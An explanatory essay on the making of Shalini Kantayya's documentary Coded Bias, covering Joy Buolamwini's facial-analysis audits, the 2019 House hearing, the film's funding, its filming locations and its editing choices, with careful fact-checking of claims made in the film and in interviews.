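# How Shalini Kantayya's Coded Bias was made and released

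## How Kantayya found the subject

*Coded Bias* is a 2020 documentary about algorithmic bias, or systematic differences in how well or how fairly an automated system treats different groups. Shalini Kantayya, a Brooklyn-based filmmaker, directed and produced it. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, who found that face-tracking software worked on her only when she wore a white mask. The film also tells the stories of other researchers, campaigners and people misjudged by automated systems in the United States, Britain and China.

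### Solar panels and science fiction

Kantayya first came to New York as an intern at Third World Newsreel, which has a large collection of political films by and about people of colour. She told Martin in *Shalini Kantayya shows how sci-fi is becoming reality in her AI doc* (2020) that she spent her first summer watching them. The films grew out of Third Cinema, a movement whose Latin American founders held that every film is political and that audiences should do more than watch. Kantayya has followed these ideas since, and calls her films a form of activism.

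Her first feature, *Catching the Sun* (2015), was about solar power and jobs. The MacArthur Foundation's *Catching the Sun* page describes three unemployed Americans at a training programme in Richmond, California. Kantayya's summary in *Meet New Day* (2016) has a wider cast: an unemployed worker, a Tea Party activist and a Chinese solar entrepreneur. Richmond was an old refinery town with high rates of asthma, cancer and unemployment. In the Carnegie Council's *Shalini Kantayya* (2017), she said the programme there gave her a glimpse of how other cities might change. Oil had concentrated wealth and power in a few hands, and she wanted to know whether solar energy could spread them out again. She covered energy again in "Power to the People", an episode of the National Geographic series *Breakthrough* broadcast in June 2017. According to TV Tango, it was about the 1.3 billion people who had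 never had electricity.

Kantayya's interest in the ideas behind *Coded Bias* predated the film. She told Mjølkeråen, for *HotDocs Interview* (2020), that all her work concerns how disruptive technology affects inequality. The solar film presents technology as a source of hope, while *Coded Bias* presents it mostly as a threat.

Kantayya also came to the subject through science fiction, which she calls her "first love". In *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, she said she had seen *Blade Runner* "way too many times". Everything she knew about artificial intelligence at the time came from directors like Steven Spielberg and Stanley Kubrick. Science fiction made her curious and later shaped some of the style of *Coded Bias*, but by her own account it did little to prepare her for how employers and police forces were already using AI.

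### Talks first, or the book?

Kantayya has given two accounts of how she found the subject, one that starts with TED talks and one that starts with a book. In Science & Film's 2020 interview *Shalini Kantayya Considers Algorithmic Justice in Coded Bias*, she said that she came across Buolamwini, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci through their TED talks, "and thought there was a story there". She gave Mjølkeråen much the same account that June. In November, she again put Buolamwini's talk first when speaking to Martin, but added that she had read O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. On Pondering AI, she started with the book, saying that she "stumbled down the rabbit hole" by reading it and found Buolamwini's talk at about the same time.

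The earlier interviews deserve slightly more weight because they are closer to the events and agree with each other. Kantayya is also a TED Fellow, so TED talks were an obvious place for her to look. But the versions differ little and name the same people. The order matters mainly because starting from O'Neil's book would have meant a film about automated scoring in general, with faces as one case, while starting from Buolamwini's talk would have meant a film about faces that later widened. The finished film has traces of both. Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that a film about facial recognition alone would have been much easier to make, and that she used facial recognition as a way into systems that are harder to see.

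On Pondering AI, Kantayya said that when she started "three years ago", she did not know what an algorithm was. The episode is undated, but she mentions that Amazon's one-year pause on selling facial recognition to police, which began in June 2020, had a few weeks left. That puts the recording in about May 2021 and the start of the project in roughly the spring of 2018.

### What O'Neil and Tufekci gave her

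O'Neil's 2016 book is about scoring systems that people can't see into when they are scored, that cover so many people that one mistake repeats thousands of times, and that do real damage when they give someone a bad score. A developer fits a model to records of past decisions, the model scores each new person, and a manager or official acts on the score. If the past decisions were discriminatory, the scores tend to be discriminatory too, but they look like mathematics. Errors are hard to catch because someone who loses a job over a low score rarely gets the chance to prove it wrong.

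The film's example is Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher who risked losing his job after an algorithm rated him ineffective. He could not check the rating. Kantayya said on Pondering AI that he challenged it and a court sided with him because a school has to say why it wants to fire a teacher. She took from O'Neil the idea of the algorithm as an "invisible gatekeeper" in hiring, health care and policing, and a suspicion of what she calls blind faith in big data.

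Tufekci contributed the political warning that people are building the tools of an authoritarian state without knowing it. Kantayya then moved on to other scholars, journalists and activists writing about the dark side of AI. Books published in 2018 alone included Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism and sexism in search results, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, on automated decisions in welfare, and Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), for the House science committee, draws on Broussard for the point that a vision of what AI might become is no substitute for what it does now. Broussard appears in the film, and Kantayya also credits her with its argument that a society will not make social progress if it lets systems repeat the data of the past.

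None of this is easy to show on screen. A score is abstract, and Kantayya had trouble finding people who even knew that an algorithm had wronged them. Buolamwini's work was easier to film because it was about faces and involved a mask.

### The mask and the mirror

People use "facial recognition" loosely for at least three different tasks. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face. Gender classification labels a detected face male or female. Face identification, the task police systems perform, matches a face to a named person in a database. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, for example, used Amazon's software to search about 350,000 mug shots, as O'Brien reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019). The mask story concerns detection, Buolamwini's audits measured gender classification, and the film's police scenes concern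 identification.

The harms differ too. Software that fails to detect a face leaves someone out, but a failed identification may lead the police to stop the wrong person. According to Buolamwini's *Written Testimony* of May 2019 to the House oversight committee, South Wales Police reported a false-positive rate of 91% and stored the faces of more than 2,400 innocent people its system had misidentified.

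Buolamwini also came to the problem through science fiction. In her first year at the Media Lab, she took a course in which students read science fiction and built something based on it. Her 2015 project, the Aspire Mirror, used a half-silvered mirror over a screen, a webcam and tracking software to make an animal or a quotation appear on the viewer's reflection and follow it. She tells the story in an essay reproduced on the Barbican Centre's *Joy Buolamwini* page. The software kept losing track of her face. Late one night she put on a white mask, and a lion appeared over her reflection. When she took the mask off, the software lost her again, though it detected her lighter-skinned colleagues almost at once.

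The mask was in Buolamwini's office by accident. She told Lee, for *When bias is coded into our technology*, that a friend had proposed a girls' night out at Halloween with masks. She bought one, but the evening turned out to be spa treatments, and she left the mask in her office out of embarrassment.

This was one person's experience with one piece of software, and at first she did not treat it as urgent. A second project, which let people paint a wall by moving their faces, used the same code and again worked poorly for darker-skinned users. A 2016 report from Georgetown Law, *The Perpetual Line-Up*, changed her mind. It found that police could search the faces of more than 117 million American adults with systems that nobody had audited for accuracy. She gave her TED talk that year. Apollo also gives 2016 as the year she founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which combines research,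 art and advocacy on harm from AI.

She then checked her claim by running her TED profile picture through several companies' systems. Most did not detect her face, and the ones that did labelled her male. She could measure that second kind of error on a large scale.

### Gender Shades

In this field, an audit is a test in which outsiders measure a system's errors for different groups. Buolamwini needed a balanced set of test photographs, but in two standard collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. So she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, built their own set for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for having many women in parliament and for the range of skin colour between them. A dermatologist assigned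 each face one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The overall results looked respectable, with between 87.9% and 93.7% of faces classified correctly. Broken down by skin type and gender, the error rates were these:

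| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the systems were wrong more than 46% of the time, as MIT News reported. With only two possible answers, a coin would have done about as well. (Some of Buolamwini's later retellings garble the numbers. The Barbican essay has 37% for darker-skinned women, and her May 2019 testimony has .08% for lighter-skinned men where the paper has 0.8%.)

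Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation for the gap. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. They did not blame skin colour alone, because facial shape, or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, may also have played a part.

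The paper came out at a good time for Kantayya, in February 2018, a few months at most before she started, and Buolamwini could explain it to people outside the field. Kantayya told Martin that she saw the potential for a story in how Buolamwini pushed from the research side while connecting with the communities that the technology could harm.

### The quarrel with Amazon

Work on the film was already under way when the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), appeared in January 2019. Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini had run new tests on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and all three had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst group fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, while IBM's only halved, to 16.7. Raji and Buolamwini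 also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Kairos, a much smaller firm, misclassified 22.50% of darker-skinned women.

Amazon objected at once. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the audit had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not facial recognition, the separate technology that police use. He added that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user discards a result. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference between six ethnic groups. ITIF, a Washington think tank, also objected to the terminology,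 complaining in its *Note to Press* (2019) that virtually all the press coverage had confused analysis with recognition.

In a reply excerpted in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019), Buolamwini argued that police can abuse such tools however accurate they are. She called on Amazon to stop their use in policing and government surveillance, and to submit its models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face software. In April a group of researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended her. They argued, O'Brien reported, that bias in one kind of system is cause for concern in the other.

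Wood was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for identifying suspects, and it is a mistake to quote the 31% figure as if it were. He also had a point about thresholds. When IBM repeated the audit on its new software and counted only results with at least 99% confidence, its error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.46%, against the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini had measured. But excluding doubtful cases makes most systems look more accurate. Amazon's test also sorted people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because it varies so much within an ethnic group.

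The evidence soon favoured the researchers on the larger question of whether the bias carries over. Later in 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that, in checking whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The size of the problem in Rekognition was harder to establish because outside testers could not download Amazon's system. All these rates describe software from before 2020, not what companies sell now.

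## Funding and filming

### Who paid

The Ford Foundation made the earliest grant on record, approving $60,000 in September 2018 for a film then called *Code for Bias*. It added $100,000 in October 2019. The Sloan Foundation gave $200,000 in 2019 under a programme that helps the public understand science. In November 2019 the Sundance Institute gave the film a production grant. Blichert's *Sundance Institute unveils Documentary Fund grantees* (2019) reported that round of grants in the trade press on 26 November. Sundance published only a total for the round, a little over $1.5 million for 47 projects, or about $32,000 each on average.

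Ford and Sloan together gave $360,000. What share of the cost that covered is unclear, because the Sloan Film Summit's *Case Study* (2022) lists the budget as undisclosed. Ford's second payment and the Sundance grant came within about three months of the January 2020 premiere, so some of this money probably went on finishing the film. (The summit's separate page, *Coded Bias*, dates the Sloan grant to 2020. Sloan's own database is the better guide.)

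Kantayya said the film was "100% funded by foundations" in Filmmaker Magazine's *Shalini Kantayya on Coded Bias*, while the case study lists her company, 7th Empire Media, under "Financing". Both can be true, because a production company can receive foundation money and spend it on the production. Ford filed its grant under 7th Empire Media. Sloan paid Women Make Movies, a New York nonprofit that also distributes the film and probably acted as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts a grant for a filmmaker and passes it on. The accounts would conflict only if 7th Empire had put in its own money. Nothing on record suggests that it did, but the known grants don't prove that foundations covered the whole budget.

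Kantayya applied for the grants. She told Filmmaker Magazine that she didn't have "enough rich friends" to raise money any other way, and that she had built her career on small grants, trying to deliver more than she promised until funders trusted her with larger ones.

### Four interviews and a lead

Kantayya worked without a shooting schedule. She began with about four core interviews and built the story from what they led her to. The crew filmed on and off, as people became available or their stories developed. In WIRED's *This Film Examines the Biases in the Code That Runs Our Lives*, she said that for two years she avoided talking to people at parties in case they asked what she was working on, because she was afraid of explaining algorithms wrongly.

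Buolamwini was not the lead from the start. Kantayya interviewed several people and told Martin that the choice "organically unfolded". The grant descriptions fit that account. Ford's describes a film about "data scientists and mathematicians" without naming anyone. Sloan's, from 2019, describes a film based on Buolamwini's work. By November 2019, Sundance was describing Buolamwini's transformation "from scientist to tireless advocate". Applicants tailor their pitches to each funder, so these descriptions are only supporting evidence.

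Kantayya did not plan a cast made up mostly of women. She says she kept finding them in her reading, and that being a woman, or Black, or gay, had helped many of these researchers notice failures that the industry missed. They were also highly qualified. Kantayya has put the number of PhDs in the film at six, seven and "something like eight" on different occasions.

During the shoot, Kantayya and Buolamwini stood side by side at a computer, and the software detected Kantayya's face but not Buolamwini's. The moment stayed with Kantayya. It reminded her of the clause in the US Constitution that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person, and she doubted that the film could convey how she had felt. The incident adds little to the mask story as evidence about the software, since it involved two people and one machine, but it let Kantayya see for herself a problem she had known from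 talks and papers.

Kantayya also staged some of the footage of Buolamwini, shooting her in slow motion to make her look heroic. She told Filmmaker Magazine that there is so much in a documentary the director can't control that she is grateful for anything she can.

### The House hearing

Kantayya has said repeatedly that she did not know she had a film until Buolamwini testified before Congress. The hearing was held on 22 May 2019 by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, chaired by Elijah Cummings, a Baltimore Democrat. Readers can check Kantayya's recollection against the committee's official transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

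Buolamwini spoke first of five witnesses. She described the white mask and said that Amazon's software had labelled Oprah Winfrey male. She summarized her audits and correctly said that the error rates were for guessing gender. She illustrated the harm of misidentification with the case of a Brown University student who received death threats after the authorities wrongly named the student as a suspect in the previous month's Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

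She asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and for a rule requiring federal agencies to disclose what face technology they use. When Cummings asked how long the moratorium should last, she said it should last until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology was mature. But she did not think accuracy would be enough, because police could use a system that worked equally well on everyone for racial profiling.

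Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, disagreed with other witnesses. He doubted that a total halt was the answer and thought that properly trained officers could use the technology well. By the end of the hearing he had moved somewhat closer to their view, saying that a lot still had to be worked out before police continued using it.

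The two parties genuinely agreed. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, objected that officials in about 18 states had let the FBI search driver's licence photographs without a vote by anyone elected. "It is time for a time out," he said. His colleague Mark Meadows told the witnesses they had found the "sweet spot" between progressives and conservatives. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, later asked Buolamwini which group the algorithms worked best on and who mostly designed them. Her answer to both questions was white men. The exchange did not distinguish between the separate tasks that face software performs.

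Kantayya's account is slightly neater than the transcript. She told Filmmaker Magazine that Ocasio-Cortez was "agreeing with Jim Jordan", and quoted Jordan as saying that 117 million people were in a police database. Jordan did make the point about unelected officials, but he cited 50 million cameras and those 18 states. The 117 million figure comes from Georgetown's report. Although Jordan and Ocasio-Cortez agreed, they never spoke to each other, because he had left for another meeting before her turn came.

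The other side also had support in both parties. A Democrat and a Republican each entered into the record a letter from ITIF, the think tank that had criticised coverage of Buolamwini's audit. IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules* (2019) quoted a warning that the technology lobby had "captured a lot of members of both parties".

Buolamwini told Lee that she was surprised by how closely the members had read her written testimony, which was about 20 pages long. Kantayya, who was there, said she learned that "our government actually works sometimes". The committee held two more hearings on the subject, but Congress did not pass the moratorium.

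### London

Kantayya went to London to film British police trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist. The police told human rights observers when the trials were taking place. In TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), she said that she "literally would not have been able to cover" such a trial in the United States, where no law would have made it visible to her.

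Other testimony at the House hearing supports her on this. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law said that Chicago and Detroit had both bought live systems. Chicago said it did not use its system, and Detroit did not deny using its own. New York police had made close to 3,000 arrests with help from face recognition, and had not told the vast majority of the people they arrested. But Kantayya goes too far when she calls the United States a "lawless country" on data protection. Illinois already required consent to use biometric data, and San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition the week before the hearing.

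Kantayya's guide in London was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Kantayya told Science & Film that for a long time "literally those three people" kept the organisation going by watching the trials and challenging them. Carlo's and Buolamwini's work was also connected independently of the film. Buolamwini cited an article by Carlo and the group's 2018 report *Face Off* in her written testimony, and the group posted a notice about it, *US Oversight Committee* (2019), the same day.

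The best-known scene from London shows police stopping a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform. Truthout's *Facial Recognition Technology and AI Are Tainted With Racial Bias* (2020), a reprint of a *Democracy Now!* interview from Sundance, includes a transcript of the clip. Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch, who has just seen the stop, tells Carlo that the system matched the boy to someone on the watchlist, and that four plainclothes officers took him down a side street and searched him. After 10 or 15 minutes they fingerprinted him, then found he was the wrong person. Ferris explains to the boy what happened and gives him the group's details. In Independent Lens's *"Coded Bias" Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kantayya said the scene moves her every time she sees it.

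The scene of police officers searching a boy is the film's strongest footage of events as they happen, and it depended on both the police's openness and the campaigners' presence. Without Ferris on the pavement, viewers would not have known why the officers were searching him.

The figures that go with the scene are easy to misread. In its review, The Psychologist reports that about 98% of matches wrongly identified innocent people. That is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of faces. If cameras scan 10,000 people and raise 50 alerts, of which one is correct, 98% of the alerts are false, but the system has misidentified fewer than one person in 200. This low error rate did not help the boy, because the police act on alerts. At the House hearing, Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union misdescribed a similar British figure as a "95 percent inaccuracy rate".

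The openness came during a trial period. In the week of the Sundance premiere, *Democracy Now!* discussed the London police's announcement that they would start using live facial recognition to look for suspects.

### Brooklyn, Houston and Philadelphia

The American stories were harder to find. Kantayya wanted people who knew that an algorithm had harmed them and had fought back. She told Mjølkeråen that she relied heavily on research by the women in the film to find the cases.

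In Brooklyn, Kantayya filmed Tranae Moran and Icemae Downes, tenants of a housing complex where the landlord, Nelson Management, wanted to install facial recognition at the entrances. Buolamwini raised their protest in her testimony, arguing that nobody should have to submit to a face scan to enter their own home, however well the software worked. Nelson Management dropped the plan in November 2019. Kantayya told WIRED that Moran had also "changed legislation", which overstates the result. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2019 to keep such systems out of federally funded housing, but it did not pass. Two of its sponsors, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, had questioned witnesses at the hearing where Buolamwini testified.

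The dispute in Houston was over before Kantayya started the film. Daniel Santos and other teachers had joined their union in suing the school district over software that scored teachers by the difference between their pupils' test results and the results predicted from earlier tests. The company that sold it kept the formula secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that their claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they had no way to verify. The teachers got most of what they wanted through this settlement, although Kantayya has implied that they got it through a court's final verdict.

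Accounts also differ on whether Santos lost his job. WIRED and the review site The Spool say the district fired him. TNW says only that his job was under threat, which fits better with Kantayya's own description. Kantayya filmed Santos afterwards, as he laid out his teaching awards and talked about how the system had dehumanised him. ITVS's *Coded Bias* page places the teachers in New York City.

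LaTonya Myers was on probation in Philadelphia. She had been home for four years, had a job and had received citations from the mayor and the city council, but her probation officer told her to report every week because an algorithm had rated her high-risk. Myers learned about the algorithm from her lawyer, Mark Houldin, who had heard it mentioned in a meeting with the probation department. She asked the officer whether anything good she had done could offset the score, and the officer said no. Houldin thought weekly reporting could have made Myers lose her job, which in turn could have made her high-risk.

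All these people had help. Santos had a union, Myers and the Brooklyn tenants had lawyers, and the London schoolboy had two campaigners standing a few metres away. This follows from how Kantayya searched, since people without such help rarely find out that there is anything to fight. As a result, the film probably makes resistance look more common and more successful than it is.

### Hangzhou

Kantayya wanted China in the film as a third approach to data. She told Martin that China gives an authoritarian government unlimited use of data, Europe treats data as a matter of human rights, and the United States has hardly any rules. She got access through a local production company and filmed a young woman in Hangzhou who pays for groceries by scanning her face. The woman says enthusiastically that someone's credit score lets her decide at once whether to trust them, which saves her the time of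 getting to know them.

Kantayya said it helped that the woman supported the system, because "it would have been dangerous for someone to speak out" against it. This is a reasonable way to treat someone who has to keep living there. But the audience hears only one view of the system, chosen partly because it was safe to express, and the woman's support means little when criticism is dangerous. The film does show Chinese dissent elsewhere, and Shelby (2021), in *Documentary Review*, mentions its treatment of protest in Hong Kong.

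A more serious complaint is that the scene gives a false picture of "social credit". Kantayya told *Democracy Now!* that the authorities in China watch people and score them, partly on what their friends do. Many Americans believed the same. At the House hearing, Jamie Raskin, a Democrat from Maryland, described a system that "pins" each citizen's reputation "at a particular number".

Researchers on China were already disputing this before Kantayya finished shooting. In *"The" Social Credit System*, Hmaidi (2018) promised a more nuanced picture than Chinese or Western media gave. *The truth about China's social credit system*, a much weaker source shared on a web forum, says more bluntly that the "Orwellian" score "simply doesn't exist" and that the government's 2014 plan for the system was 16,000 characters of vague official prose.

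They were right that there was no single score. In 2019, "social credit" covered a mixture of court blacklists, which kept people with unpaid debts off planes and fast trains; points schemes that some cities were trying out; and private ratings such as Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the Hangzhou company Alibaba. The woman's remarks about whom to trust fit a private rating at least as well as a government one. Reviewers did not learn any of this from the film. The Film Stage's *SXSW Review* describes "a draconian social credit score" used as social policy.

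Kantayya defends the scene as being about everyone. People in democracies judge each other by their follower counts, she told Mjølkeråen, and companies score them all the time. Loud and Clear Reviews' *Coded Bias Film Review* similarly praises her for using a familiar fear of China to ask Western viewers why they trust their own corporations. This justifies the comparison, but the description of China is still inaccurate. An accurate description would have served her better, because China's mix of private ratings and official blacklists is much closer to American life than a single score that covers everything.

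The objection also does not address the surveillance itself. Garvie told the committee that the Chinese government was trying to add every citizen's face to its databases and to identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their features.

### How close the film stands to the campaign

The Algorithmic Justice League has a page about the film that is frank about its purpose. According to the page, *Coded Bias* "follows the Algorithmic Justice League's journey" towards the first American legislation to limit facial recognition. It then asks readers to host a screening, join the movement and donate to AJL. (The film could not have followed the very first such law, given what Illinois and San Francisco had already done.)

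AJL was the film's subject and helped promote it once it was finished, but there is no sign that AJL was a producer. The case study credits Kantayya as producer, Sabine Hoffman as co-producer and Michael Beddoes as field producer in Britain, and the known money came from foundations. However, the film-makers and the people they filmed were not always clearly separate. The case study describes Meredith Broussard, one of the main experts on screen, as also a consultant on the film.

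Critics noticed the film's campaigning tone but did not much mind it. The Spool found some of the graphics "more advocacy video than feature documentary", a criticism of polish more than argument. shkspr.mobi's *Movie Review* said Kantayya had simplified some arguments to change minds in 90 minutes, and called that understandable. Shelby, a sociologist writing for a scholarly society, considered the politics a strength. She recommended the film for teaching and pointed readers to Kantayya's Activist Toolkit, which has a glossary and advice on starting local discussions about data rights.

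Kantayya has never claimed to be neutral, and a documentary does not have to be. Her closeness to the campaign gave her less reason to look for arguments for these systems. The contributors Shelby lists are all critics, and a viewer who wanted the best case for police use would do better with Alexander's testimony. But campaigners also took her to places she could not have found alone, including the London street where the police stopped the boy.

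## Editing the research into a story

When Kantayya started cutting, she had interviews with highly qualified researchers, stories from three continents and a subject that mostly can't be filmed. Shah, a writer who interviewed her in 2020, asked whether she had always meant to move from facial recognition to automated systems in general. Kantayya said she "definitely did not know that narrative" when she began, and described trying to work out how to combine so many people's research.

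Kantayya decided to tell the story through one person. People "don't care about issues", she told WIRED. "They care about people." Facial recognition similarly made the technology's problems easier to grasp. Anyone can see that something is wrong when software fails to detect a face, which makes it easier to believe that a credit score could contain a hidden error.

### Following Buolamwini

PBS's captions for the broadcast version show the order of the scenes. The film starts with the mask. Buolamwini looks into the data behind the software, tries other companies' systems, and then hears O'Neil speak at the Harvard Book Store. O'Neil explains how companies score people for loans and jobs. The film moves to police cameras in London and then to Hong Kong, where protesters use laser pointers to disrupt the cameras. Buolamwini then visits the Brooklyn tenants.

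The film turns to hidden systems right after that visit. Buolamwini moves from discussing voice assistants and Snapchat filters, which people know they are using, to algorithms that may decide their college admission and credit without their knowledge. News reports follow about Apple's credit card, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and a UnitedHealth algorithm that put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. The film later covers the Houston teachers, then sentencing and probation in Pennsylvania. It returns to facial recognition with Hangzhou and the London schoolboy before Buolamwini takes the train to Washington.

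The film is easy to follow, but its scenes are not in chronological order. Buolamwini talks about starting the Algorithmic Justice League well into the film, after her 2019 quarrel with Amazon, but she founded it in 2016. O'Neil even says on screen that Buolamwini decided to start it on the day they met at the bookshop. The film also puts Jordan's call for a time-out after Ocasio-Cortez's questions, and San Francisco's ban on facial recognition after the House hearing, though the call and the ban came first. This reordering makes Buolamwini's career seem to lead directly to Capitol Hill and her testimony seem more effective than it was, though it doesn't affect her findings.

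### Three editors

Kantayya edited the film with Zachary Ludescher and Alexandra Gilwit. She told Filmmaker Magazine that she did much of the scene work and overall structure herself because the interviews were so dense. Ludescher and Gilwit alternated between editing and special effects, which helped because the team couldn't tell whether some scenes would work until the effects were roughly in place. The Sloan Film Summit case study also credits two story consultants, Paul Rachman and Christopher Seward.

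Kantayya wanted the result to be "palatable", which meant leaving out a lot. She told Independent Lens that she had enough unused material on health care, hiring and sentencing for a series. Health care lost the most. The UnitedHealth story gets two sentences from a newsreader, and nobody in the film explains how the algorithm went wrong.

The film gives hiring a little more attention, but some of what it says is inaccurate. Broussard says that Amazon's tool "rejected all résumés from women". According to Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Another speaker says a judge found that the Houston teachers' rights had been violated, but the judge had only let their claim go to trial. The editing may have removed a qualification in each case, or the speakers may have simplified as they talked,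 but one more sentence would have fixed either error.

### Tay finds a voice

An AI narrator links many of the scenes. Its first lines come from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a millennial woman and to learn from its conversations. Users got it to post racist and misogynistic abuse, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

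Tay wrote tweets and had no voice, so the film-makers added one. San Jose Inside's *Civil Rights Issues Related to Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of tweets at 96,000 and describes a robotic voice reading some of them in the film over a moving waveform. TNW was wrong to call this "the real voice of Tay", although Kantayya has described it in much the same way. She does not say in her interviews who or what produced the voice.

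Kantayya told Filmmaker Magazine that half of the film uses Tay. Going by the captions, Tay speaks only twice, in a cheerful greeting at the start and in a burst of hatred near the middle. The narrator then says that Microsoft has shut Tay off, "but I come in many forms". From there an actor reads scripted lines in a woman's voice that she compares to Apple's Siri. These lines often introduce the next subject. Just before the section on teachers, the narrator calls itself an invisible gatekeeper, and just before the one on sentencing, it admits that it sometimes misclassifies people.

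Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that she wanted viewers to ask whether they would let "that same technology" decide on health care, jobs and prison terms. But Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from strangers, used different technology from Houston's software, which calculated teachers' scores from test results. Both depend on the data people give them, and the film makes this point well when a speaker stresses that human beings trained Tay.

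The narrator also conflicts with what the experts say. Broussard explains early on that real AI is "just math" and that robots that think like people are imaginary. A voice that talks about its own power and says "trust me" presents AI as one of those imaginary robots. It also draws attention away from the people who own the software, who are O'Neil's main worry.

### HAL and the surveillance screen

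Kantayya modelled the narrator on HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). *Coded Bias* plays HAL's boast that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and cuts back to *2001* right after Tay's outburst. *Coded Bias* ends with "The Blue Danube", the waltz from Kubrick's space scenes. But when Kantayya asked a high-school audience whether anyone had seen *2001*, nobody raised a hand. "Basically you didn't get the reference," she recalled thinking. The film's *Educational Discussion Guide* (2020) explains who HAL is.

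The film also uses clips of the Terminator, C-3PO and Commander Data to illustrate Broussard's point about Hollywood. A clip from *Minority Report*, in which advertisements greet Tom Cruise's character by name, leads into Tufekci's discussion of targeted advertising.

The film also uses graphics that imitate a surveillance camera's display. Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that she wanted to show the AI's point of view and "capabilities that already exist today". The captions note a buzzing display when Buolamwini first wonders why the software can't find her face, and the same buzz just before LaTonya Myers describes being put on high-risk probation. The sound links a failure that viewers can see to one they can't, as Kantayya intended. It also obscures a difference between the two cases, because Myers's score came from data about her and had nothing to do with her face.

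### The Facebook voting experiment

Tufekci's account of a Facebook experiment takes up only a few sentences of the film. The experiment was a randomised trial with 61 million adult users on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* explains that 98% of them saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. Of the rest, some saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group saw no message, according to Kiderra's *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout* (2012). The researchers then matched about 6 million users to public voting records.

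*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reported the results in *Nature*. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the estimate into about 60,000 people who voted because they had seen the message and another 280,000 who voted because it had reached their close friends. When the team repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, the estimates were 90,000 and 180,000. The effects were small but applied to a very large number of people; the 2012 message raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44.

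In the film, Tufekci says Facebook "moved 300,000 people to the polls" by showing a slight variation once. This rounds down the 340,000 in the transcript of her 2017 TED talk. Kantayya's figure, "in excess of over 300,000", is also fair, though she dates the *Nature* paper to 2010, the year of the experiment. She describes the study as evidence about "imperceptible changes in the way the algorithms work", but it tested a banner that users could plainly see, though they couldn't see that other people had a different one.

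The film leaves out the control group and the friends, who account for about four-fifths of the extra votes. Leaving out the friends is a pity, because the study's most interesting result was that people mostly responded to other people they knew. That result would have suited a film about how people and machines influence each other.

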